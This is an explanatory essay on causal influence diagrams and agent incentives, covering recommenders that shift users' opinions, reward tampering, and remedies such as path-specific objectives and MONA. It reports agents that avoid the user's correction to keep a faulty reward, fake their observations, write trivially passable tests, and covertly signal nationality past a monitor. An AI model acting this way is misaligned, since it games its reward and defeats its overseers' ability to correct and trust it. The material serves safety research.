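The recommender chooses posts based on a model of the user's original opinion. The posts and the original opinion determine the user's final opinion, and that opinion and the posts determine the clicks. The choice of posts therefore affects clicks directly, because some posts suit the user better than others, and also through the final opinion, because the posts have changed what the user responds to.

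Everitt and colleagues do not specify the equations, so the numbers below are only an illustration. Let D be the posts (political or apolitical), let O be the user's opinion after reading them (heated or calm), and let U be 1 for a click.

| Probability | Political posts | Apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|
| The user becomes heated | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A heated user clicks | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A calm user clicks | 0.3 | 0.5 |

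Political posts get 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 clicks per user, and apolitical posts get 0.50. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore shows political posts.

### Nested counterfactuals

To find out how much of the 0.70 comes from changing opinions, we need to imagine a user who sees political posts but holds the opinion they would have had after apolitical ones. No real user is in that position, but we can still calculate the answer with a structural causal model.

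Let the noise term for opinion, e, be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A user who sees political posts becomes heated if e is below 0.8. For apolitical posts, the threshold is 0.1. So 10% of users become heated whatever they see, 20% stay calm whatever they see, and the other 70% become heated only if they see political posts.

The calculation has two steps. First, apply do(D = apolitical) and note each user's opinion, keeping their noise term as it is. Then go back to the model in which the recommender shows political posts, and set each user's opinion to the value just noted. This is a nested counterfactual, because the value used in one intervention is itself the result of another. Everitt and colleagues write it as U with the subscript O_d, where d is the alternative decision. Only 10% of users are now heated, so the expected number of clicks is

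0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

Political posts get 0.20 more clicks than apolitical ones in total. If users' opinions were held at what they would be after seeing apolitical posts, political posts would get 0.15 fewer clicks. Their effect on opinion adds 0.35. In this example, users like the political posts less at first, and those posts get more clicks only because they change users' opinions.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, setting X to the value it would have had under some other decision would change expected utility. Here the two expected utilities are 0.35 and 0.70, so the recommender has such an incentive on opinion. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for a research group on causal incentives, explain the definition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X,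 and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if the copy that works through X affects utility.

### Value of information and response incentives

The other incentives are easier to see in a second example from Everitt and colleagues, in which a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of race or gender. In this imaginary population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects their education, and gender affects none of these. The model sees the applicant's high school and gender.

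```
(race) ──→ (high school) ──→ (education) ──→ (grade) ──→ <accuracy>
                 ┊                                           ↑
                 └┄┄→ [predicted grade] ─────────────────────┘
                              ↑
(gender) ┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┘
```

Suppose half of the students attend a strong school, where 70% go on to pass at university, and half attend a weak school, where 40% do. The model predicts pass or fail and scores 1 for a correct prediction. Its best policy is to predict a pass for students from the strong school and a fail for students from the weak one, which is right 65% of the time. Without data on the school, its best policy would be to predict a pass for everyone, which is right 55% of the time.

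A variable has value of information if the agent could get higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. The high school has value of information here because observing it raises expected utility by 0.10. To apply the graphical criterion, we add an information link from the variable to the decision if there isn't one already. The variable can then have value of information unless the decision and its other observations d-separate it from the utility, meaning that they block every path that could carry information between the variable and the utility. Gender fails this test because it carries no information about grades. Race fails too, because knowing the high school already provides any information race could give about a student's grade.

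A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would change its decision under some intervention on that variable. The minimal reduction of a graph is what remains after deleting every information link that fails the test for value of information. The graph permits a response incentive on a variable if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to the decision. The link from gender to the predicted grade is deleted, so gender has no response incentive. The path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains. For some students, changing their race in the model would change their school and therefore the prediction.

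The response incentive criterion is related to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race or other sensitive attribute been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard for an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on it. The older criterion was only whether the attribute is an ancestor of the decision, which is true of both race and gender here. In this example, training for accuracy creates an incentive to discriminate by race but not by gender, though a badly trained model could still discriminate by gender.

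A variable can have a response incentive without value of information, or the reverse. When the model has access to the high school, race has a response incentive but no value of information. Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school from the model, which removes the response incentive but gives race value of information. Suppose two racial groups are equally large, and 80% of one and 20% of the other attend the strong school. A model with access to race would then be right 59% of the time instead of 55%. Adding an input that happens to correlate with race would therefore bring the problem back.

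Hiding the school also makes the model's predictions less accurate. The only input left is gender, which doesn't help predict grades, so the model can do no better than give every applicant the same prediction. A real university would have other inputs, but it would have to check each of them for the problem that hiding the school was meant to fix.

### Value of control and instrumental control

A variable has value of control if the agent could get higher expected utility by also choosing the rule that sets it. The grade predictor would be right 70% of the time instead of 65% if it could send everybody to the strong school, because grades there are easier to predict. But its prediction has no effect on where anyone went to school. Because a variable can have value of control even when the agent can't affect it, value of control is a poor guide to what the agent will try to change.

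An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent can influence the variable. In the recommender's diagram, every variable except the decision can have value of control, including the user's original opinion, which is fixed before the recommender acts. Only the influenced opinion and the clicks lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so only they can have an instrumental control incentive.

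| Concept | Meaning for a variable X | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observing X would raise the best attainable utility | A path that carries information from X to the utility, given the decision and its other observations |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy responds to some change in X | A directed path from X to the decision, in the minimal reduction |
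| Value of control | Choosing the rule for X would raise the best attainable utility | A directed path from X to the utility, in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision changes utility by way of X | A directed path from the decision through X to the utility |

### What the graph can rule out

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four criteria are sound and complete for graphs with one decision. Soundness means that if a graph fails a criterion, no model with that graph has the corresponding incentive. Completeness means that if a graph meets the criterion, at least one model with that graph does, so improving the criterion would require information beyond the graph.

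To prove the instrumental control criterion sound, suppose first that no directed path leads from the decision to X. Changing the decision then leaves X as it was. If instead no directed path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't affect the utility. In both cases, replacing X with its value under another decision leaves the utility unchanged, so there is no incentive. To prove completeness, take any graph with a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it has under decision 0, the utility would fall to 0, so this model has the incentive.

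The model in the completeness proof is artificial, and other models with the same graph may have no incentive. For example, suppose users click apolitical posts with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. Apolitical posts are then optimal, and because clicks on them don't depend on opinion, the instrumental control incentive disappears, even though the graph's arrows are unchanged. The graph alone can prove that an incentive is absent, but proving that one is present or measuring its strength requires numerical values.

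Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has yet worked out how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. Variables that are not d-separated in a graph are dependent in almost all models with that graph, and Carey suggests that a similar argument might work for incentives. The graphical criteria are most useful when designers know which variables affect which but do not know the equations. Designers often know the graph's structure because they built the agent and chose its objective.

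An agent can also have an incentive on a variable without intending to influence it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. This is also the criterion for instrumental control, but the definitions differ. Under an earlier definition of intent, the recommender intends its effect on opinion if a worse policy would do as well as the chosen one once given the same effect. In the example, apolitical posts would earn only 0.50 from heated users, less than the 0.70 that political posts earn. By this test the recommender does not intend to heat opinions, since it would show political posts even if users were going to be heated anyway. Carey adds a reverse test, under which the effect is intended if the chosen policy would do as badly as the worse one without it. Political posts would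 then earn 0.35, less than the 0.50 of apolitical posts, so by this test the recommender does intend to heat opinions. The reverse test seems closer to what people mean when they accuse a recommender of manipulation.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Since the incentive requires a path from the decision through opinion to the reward, removing either half removes the incentive. The recommender will always influence opinion to some degree, but its designers can choose what it is rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues propose training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks it predicts. The influenced opinion then has no arrow into the reward. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still tries to find posts that the user would like.

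In the numerical example, suppose 10% of users are heated before they see anything. The model predicts 0.35 clicks for political posts and 0.50 for apolitical ones, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. Actual clicks fall from 0.70 to 0.50, a drop that a company would notice.

The prediction has to be about the original user. If the developers train the click model on records of people who have been reading political posts for months, 80% of whom are heated, it will predict 0.70 for political posts and the recommender will go back to showing them. The diagram would still have no arrow from influenced opinion to reward, because the influence happened while the developers were collecting the training data. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click model on how people respond to each post when they see it on its own.

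### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this fix into a general method. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to decide which beliefs its recommender should encourage. Market prices are another example. Ordinary trading moves them all the time, but the law may forbid traders to influence them on purpose.

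Penalising harmful changes would require the designers to say which changes are harmful. Farquhar and colleagues instead train the agent on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate variable. For the recommender, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a default action, say apolitical posts.
2. Work out what each user's opinion would be under the default. Here 10% of users would be heated.
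3. Hold opinions at those values and calculate the expected clicks for each action. Political posts earn 0.35 and apolitical posts 0.50.
4. Take the action with the higher number, which is apolitical posts.

The recommender can still respond to opinions that change for other reasons. If a news event makes most users' opinions more heated, the recommender starts from those new opinions when it makes its next decision.

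The recommender's behavior depends heavily on the choice of default. With political posts as the default, 80% of users would be heated in step 2, political posts would score 0.70, and the recommender would show them. Even a default that picks posts at random would leave 45% of users heated, and political posts would still be shown because they would score 0.525 against 0.50. The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion in any of these cases, since the score is calculated with opinion taken as given, but with two of the three defaults it heats most of its users anyway. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a policy that the designers trust. If that is too hard to simulate, they suggest using a rule for how opinions normally develop or holding opinions at their current values, which is what rewarding predicted clicks from a frozen model of the user does.

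Estimating these quantities is also difficult. Ordinary experiments are enough when there is a single decision and the noise terms are independent. Over several steps, the calculation may need a variable's value under the actual action for one path to the reward and its value under the default for another. No experiment can put one user through both, but a simulator can run the same user twice with the same noise terms. Carey points to work by Carroll and colleagues showing that, under certain assumptions, developers can infer a user's hidden preferences from gradual changes in behaviour and then estimate the clicks the user would have given.

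### Experiments with an ice cream and a simulated feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a tiny environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a reward of 1 by the long path and 10 by the short path, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the way.

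An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues trained another agent on a path-specific objective that held the person's position fixed on the path. Barging is useless under that assumption, so the agent took the long way and earned 1. When they made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident. It then took the short path, since the person was already in the river, and its average reward rose to 1.43. On a corrected score that deducted 11 for barging, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

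Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for barging would have worked just as well in their first experiment. Their method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty, and their second experiment is closer to those cases. It uses a simulated feed built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article come back more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they are shown. A population of small neural networks learns to recommend articles, and every ten steps the training process replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection can favor networks whose users have become easy to predict.

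The path-specific version calculated the selection score as if users' preferences had not responded to the recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues tried setting those preferences to their starting values, to the values they would reach under random recommendations, and to values given by a simple rule for natural drift. Over 100 runs, all three methods reduced the drift in preferences by a similar amount, though the one based on random recommendations did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, users' loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

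Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to keep moving the recommenders to new groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit from the changes it had caused. In this experiment, the swapping slowed drift at first but led to more drift by the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate. Users grow more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them their favourite topic narrows their tastes without having any incentive to do so. Random recommendations also caused some drift.

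### Changing opinions without an incentive

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) objected that the predicted-clicks remedy removes the recommender's incentive to change its users' opinions but does not stop it from changing them. If what the original user would click on is correlated with what would change the user's opinion, a recommender that maximises predicted clicks will change opinions systematically.

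Suppose calm users clicked political posts with probability 0.55 instead of 0.3. The original users, 10% of whom are heated, would then click political posts at a rate of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.575. This is higher than the 0.50 for apolitical posts, so under either remedy the recommender would choose political posts, and 80% of users would end up heated, as with the original recommender. This happens because the posts that users already like happen to be the ones that inflame them, and neither remedy penalizes changes in opinion.

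Farquhar and colleagues accept the point and say that earlier proposals of the same kind have the same unacknowledged weakness. Their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already meet influences from many directions, but they don't prove this and say that stability is hard to prove in general. One can show that a system is unstable by finding an ordinary behaviour that does harm, as in their own simulated feed.

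Carey responds by defining another concept, the impact incentive, which includes side effects. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable by more than a chosen amount from its value under some baseline policy. The graph permits one whenever the variable and some utility are both descendants of the decision, even if the variable does not affect the utility. In the modified example, political posts change the opinions of 70% of users compared with a baseline of apolitical posts, so there is an impact incentive under either remedy.

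To reduce changes in users' opinions, designers can subtract a penalty for every user whose opinion differs from the baseline. With ordinary clicks as the reward, political posts earn 0.75 in the modified example, and a penalty above about 0.36 per changed user makes apolitical posts the better choice. But the penalty adds an arrow from opinion to the objective, so the recommender again has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, now to keep it where it would have been. This would include an incentive to counteract a friend's argument or a good newspaper article that changed a user's mind. Carey therefore recommends path-specific objectives when designers want to prevent manipulation but welcome other changes. Penalties suit cases where the designers know what they want to protect, such as users whom political campaigners are trying to radicalise.

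The objection limits what an incentive analysis can guarantee. Some of the content people already want probably also changes their opinions, so designers would need to measure a recommender's effect on opinions even after removing its incentive to change them.

### Several decisions

A real recommender chooses posts repeatedly. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision criteria to such a system. The first treats the whole policy as a single decision. This works when there is only one agent, but it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. The second analyses one decision at a time and holds the policies for the other decisions fixed. This can mislead, because an agent's later policies, or those of other agents, may adapt.

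Carey illustrates the dependence between decisions with a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. An agent that sets the first digit to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the second, but an agent that sets the first to 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is. One can therefore ask whether an incentive exists for all optimal policies, for some optimal policy, for all policies, or for at least one policy. The last condition is the easiest to meet. It is equivalent to asking whether the incentive could exist if all the other decisions were chance variables, so the single-decision criteria still apply. If they rule out an incentive in this sense, they rule it out in all four.

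The result can also depend on what the modeler treats as the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, about Q-learning. This method learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole learner is the agent and reward is its utility, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, with the estimate as its utility, its effect on the future state is a side effect. The program and its behavior are the same in both cases, so a finding of no incentive is reassuring only if the diagram treats the right thing as the agent.

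### Measurements on X

Recent studies of X, formerly Twitter, provide evidence about some of the arrows in the recommender's diagram. The arrow from posts to opinion is the easiest to test, because researchers can assign people to different feeds, which is an intervention on D. *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms* (LaStoria, 2026) summarises one such experiment, published in *Nature*. In 2023 researchers paid volunteers to stay on either the chronological feed or the algorithmic one. Moving people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their views in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine. It had no significant effect on which party they identified with or on hostility between the parties.

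Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after switching the algorithm off. In terms of the diagram, the list of accounts a user follows is another variable between posts and opinion, and it keeps its value when the intervention ends. A remedy that only changes what the recommender does next would not change that list.

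The experiment is evidence that political opinions are not stable, at least on these topics. It does not show an instrumental control incentive, which also requires that the changed opinions increase engagement. Testing that would require showing the same posts to both groups afterwards and comparing how often they click.

Engagement can also be a poor sign of what users want. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's algorithm favours posts that go against users' own values. The likely reason is that people reply to posts they dislike, and replies make posts more visible. The study covered 715 American users, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), and the effect was stronger among Democrats. It measured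 what people saw, not whether their opinions changed. But it suggests that removing the path through opinion would not be enough to give users what they want, because posts that annoy them would still raise engagement through the direct path from posts to engagement.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls the findings on short-term changes in belief mixed and points to a different route. Ranking rewards some messages over others, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Everitt and colleagues' diagram has no variable for the people who write the posts. Adding one creates a path from the recommender's decision through the writers to future clicks, without passing through any reader's opinion. A path-specific objective that holds readers' opinions fixed would leave this path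 open. The recommender could still gain clicks by encouraging writers to produce inflammatory posts, and readers' opinions would then change as a side effect.

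## An agent that can change its own reward function

The recommender could change its users, but not the rule that turned their clicks into reward. Such a rule is usually a program running on a computer, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) adds this program to the causal graph as a variable and works out which kinds of agent have a reason to interfere with it. The paper calls this interference reward tampering, and the agent can do it by changing either the reward function itself or the information it receives.

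A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game, so a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Similarly, rats in a 1954 experiment pressed a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and some forgot to eat and sleep.

### Rocks and diamonds

The main example is a small grid with one diamond and two rocks, which the agent can push around. The designers want the diamond in a marked goal area and the rocks outside it. At every step the agent receives

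reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended weights are d = +1 and r = −1. The program starts with the opposite weights, d = −1 and r = +1, so at first it rewards rocks. A user stands on one tile and corrects both weights when the agent steps there. Stepping on a second tile directly flips the sign of d, and stepping on a third directly flips the sign of r.

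Let F* be the intended reward function, and let F1 and F2 be the functions the program implements at steps 1 and 2. Leaving out the first state, the graph looks like this:

```
 (F*) ────────────┐
   │              ↓
   └──→ (F1) ──→ (F2) ──→ <R2>
                  ↑        ↑
                 [A1] ──→ (S2)
```

The value of F2 is a rule that determines how the reward R2 depends on the state S2. Two directed paths lead from the action A1 to the reward. The path A1 → S2 → R2 runs through the state of the grid, which is what the user cares about. The path A1 → F2 → R2 runs through the reward function, and the agent can use this path to raise its reward without doing anything for the user.

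A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of its rewards. It gets 2 per step if it leaves the weights alone and brings in both rocks, 1 if it lets the user correct the weights and brings in the diamond, and 3 if it sets both weights to +1 and brings in all three objects. In a long enough episode, the optimal agent therefore takes the third option.

Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which the designers expect the implemented reward function to become the intended one. They say that an agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by breaking one of those conditions. Here the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the weight tiles. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the weights would be part of the state, and flipping one would look like any other move.

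### Judging the future by the current reward function

One remedy is to make the agent score its plans with the reward function it has now. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. At step 1, the agent predicts the states that a plan would lead to and adds up the rewards that F1 would give them. Its objective changes from

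R(S2; F2) + R(S3; F3) + … to R(S2; F1) + R(S3; F1) + …

Later reward functions no longer have arrows into the rewards the agent maximises at step 1. The agent can't change F1 either, because F1 comes before its first action.

The agent's later actions will still follow its later reward functions. It might bring in rocks for a while and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for the diamond. This is called time-inconsistency, and an agent can either plan for it or ignore it.

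An agent that plans for changes to its reward function works backwards. It first finds the best last action under every possible reward function, then the best action before that, and so on. For this agent, one path through the next reward function remains: A1 → F2 → A2 → S3 → R3. Changing F2 changes what the agent will do at step 2, and F1 scores the result. In the grid, a corrected agent would bring in the diamond, which scores −1 per step under the original weights. An uncorrected agent would bring in two rocks, which scores +2. The agent therefore walks around the user, keeps its faulty reward function and gathers rocks. It also avoids the weight tiles, because setting d to +1 would lead it to add the diamond and lower its score under the original weights to +1. In 2008 the researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents would generally try to preserve their goals in this way.

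An agent that ignores time-inconsistency makes its plans as if its current reward function would determine all its future actions. The graph it plans with has no arrow from F2 to A2, so no directed path leads from A1 through F2 to a reward. It expects to gather rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on a weight tile. When it passes the user, the weights change, and at the next step it replans with the corrected function and goes for the diamond. Work on agents that accept interruption uses the same idea.

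This second agent succeeds partly because the user's tile is next to the agent's start, on its way to the objects. An agent indifferent to correction won't make a detour to get it, so if the user were in a far corner, this agent would bring in the rocks first.

Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some existing algorithms already either take time-inconsistency into account or ignore it. Some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, may take it into account. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will come next, so it may ignore it.

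### Three missing arrows

These results depend on three assumptions, each of which rules out certain arrows in the graph.

The first assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The causal graph therefore has no direct arrow from the reward function to later states. If other agents can read the reward function and will cooperate only with agents that value cooperation, the agent has a reason to rewrite it to win their trust, even if the agent scores its plans with its current reward function.

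The second assumption is that once the agent knows the current state and action, reward functions give it no further information about how the state will change. Without this assumption, an agent that plans for changes might alter its reward function to see how the user responds, because the response could reveal something useful about the environment. An agent that ignores changes doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions and so sees no value in what they could reveal.

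The third is that reward functions are state-based, meaning they score the state of the world and not which reward function is installed. If F1 gave a bonus of 5 for every step at which the rock weight was −1, tampering would be part of the agent's current goal, and it would go straight to the tile that flips the weight.

Everitt and colleagues say these assumptions would be easy to miss without a causal graph, and they don't expect them to hold fully in many settings. The first assumption looks hardest to guarantee for a commercial AI system, because customers and competitors respond to what they believe the system is trained to do.

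### Learning a goal that the agent cannot influence

An agent that ignores future corrections also can't prepare for them. Uninfluenceable learning takes a different approach. The agent learns its reward function from information the user provides, but its actions can't change which function it should expect to learn.

Direct learning makes the intended reward function F* the agent's objective. The agent never observes F*, but it has a prior over F* and updates it on the user's data, such as corrections or demonstrations. The causal graph has an arrow to the rewards from F* but none from the data, so every directed path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. Under the three assumptions, adapted to data, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative about F*.

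Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds without rocks or rocks without diamonds. If it collects rocks without asking, it expects a reward of (2 − 2)/2 = 0 per step, and it also expects 0 from collecting the diamond. If it visits the user first, it can collect the diamond in one case and both rocks in the other, for an average of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. It therefore goes to the user as soon as possible. It gains nothing by stepping on the weight tiles, because they don't change what the user wants.

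The weak point is the likelihood, which gives the probability of the data under each possible goal. The agent never observes F*, so it can't learn the likelihood, and the designers must supply it. A common choice assumes that the user acts more or less rationally. That assumption fails for data the agent has corrupted, so the agent may mistake the effects of its own tampering for evidence of what the user wants. The sequence model in the box game made a similar error by treating its own choice of box as evidence about the prize.

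Counterfactual reward functions avoid the need to specify a likelihood by hand. The agent is scored by the reward function that the program would have had if a fixed safe policy had been choosing the actions. This requires two versions of the same events, which a twin network shows side by side. In the drawing, primes mark the version in which the safe policy acts:

```
 [A1] ──→ (S2) ──────→ <R2>
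   │                    ↑
   └────→ (F2)          │
           ↑            │
          (F*)          │
           ↓            │
 (A1′) ─→ (F2′) ────────┘
```

A twin network has two copies of every variable that the agent's choice could affect. Variables outside the agent's influence, such as F*, appear only once, so the user and their wishes are the same in both versions. The reward combines the actual state S2 with the hypothetical reward function F2′. No directed path leads from A1 to F2′, so the agent cannot change the function used to compute its reward.

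The calculation has three steps:

1. Predict the states and reward functions that would follow from a plan.
2. Infer what the user wants from the sequence, and work out what the reward function would have been under the safe policy.
3. Score the predicted states with that function.

Suppose the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there. Under that policy, the user would have set d = +1 and r = −1. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can infer these values, so it gathers the diamond and has nothing to gain by walking around the user.

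The safe policy matters as much as the default action did for the recommender. If the safe policy were for the agent to stand still at the start, nobody would correct the weights in the hypothetical version, and the agent would gather rocks. This kind of agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

The table compares the five designs. The last column scores each final arrangement by the intended weights.

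| Design | Behaviour in the grid | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both weights to +1 and brings in everything | −1 |
| Current reward function, planning for changes | Avoids the user and brings in both rocks | −2 |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Passes the user and brings in the diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | Visits the user to learn the goal, then brings in the diamond | 1 |
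| Counterfactual reward function | Predicts the user's correction and brings in the diamond | 1 |

The agent that protects its reward function does worse than the one that tampers because the function it protects is wrong. If the initial weights had been right, protecting them would have helped by preventing accidental changes.

Both forms of uninfluenceable learning leave the agent with an incentive to get information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could get information by forcefully interrogating the user. They suggest a combination in which the agent learns its goal from the user and ignores future changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch it off without the agent resisting.

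### Fooling the reward function

None of this protects the information that the reward function receives. A self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug that makes its GPS report that it has arrived. Its reward function would be intact but would be scoring a false position.

To model this, Everitt and colleagues add a variable V for how the world's state determines the observation O. The path A1 → V2 → O2 → R2 can then give a standard agent an incentive to tamper with its input. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it last saw in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

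Taping over the lens also blocks the view the agent needs to find its way. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one and still see, so separate cameras would strengthen the incentive to tamper.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, the designers can write a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that sequence. In the second grid, the sequence is one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it has little practical use, because designers who know the right moves could program them directly. A more useful function would have to detect success however the agent achieved it. A history-based function also can't prevent tampering with the function itself, since it no longer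 determines the reward once another function has replaced it.

The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans ahead needs a model to predict what it will see. In the grid, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view later, so it needs to know where the real diamond is to predict accurately. If the reward is computed from that belief, the agent gets no reward for taping pictures to the lens.

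The agent might instead tamper with its predictive model. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), but after retraining it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old order would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to protect its predictive model from retraining, while one that ignores them has no incentive to influence the model. The remedy also requires that the reward function interprets beliefs correctly and that the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

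### Rewarding one step at a time

Most tampering takes at least two steps: the agent changes something now and collects the reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to do this by leaving later rewards out of the agent's objective. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses its action to maximise the current reward plus all expected future rewards. A MONA agent maximises only

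current reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, stepping on a weight tile would bring such an agent no later benefit. It would move towards the diamond because the overseer approves of each step in that direction.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA with causal influence diagrams. They prove that an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on the states and rewards of all later steps, whereas a MONA agent has one only on the state, reward and approval of the current step. A MONA agent can therefore still have a reason to deceive the overseer about its current action. They describe the predicted-clicks remedy for the recommender as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

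The MONA experiments used three settings, with the same rewards at each step for the ordinary and MONA agents. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, so it earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

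In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while a positive cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both agents learned to avoid the penalty. But the ordinary agent's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality, because it conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's expenses as leaving a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income.

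The researchers confirmed this by intervening on nationality throughout the data while leaving the rest of each application unchanged. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without information about nationality.

The third setting involves input tampering. An agent in a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but it still did so over a range of planning horizons without blocking the camera.

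The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variation on the loan experiment, the overseer ran the rest of the task with a frozen copy of the decision-maker and based its approval on the result. The agent learned to hint at nationality in ways that influenced the frozen copy, and the decisions depended on nationality again. Basing approval on the result restores a path in the diagram from the summary, through the later decision, to the agent's objective.

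MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. The programming agent could still look at the tests and write code that returned the expected answer for each one. Another drawback is that the agent won't learn good long-term plans that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake. They do not recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

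### Do trained systems seek reward?

All these incentive results concern policies that are optimal for some objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a system trained on rewards usually won't have reward as its main goal. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When people reward a robot for putting away rubbish, its network has probably just been processing information about rubbish, so training strengthens its tendency to find and remove rubbish. The robot may later learn that a button controls its reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to press that button.

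Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce systems that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes along with it. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people don't make that their overriding aim.

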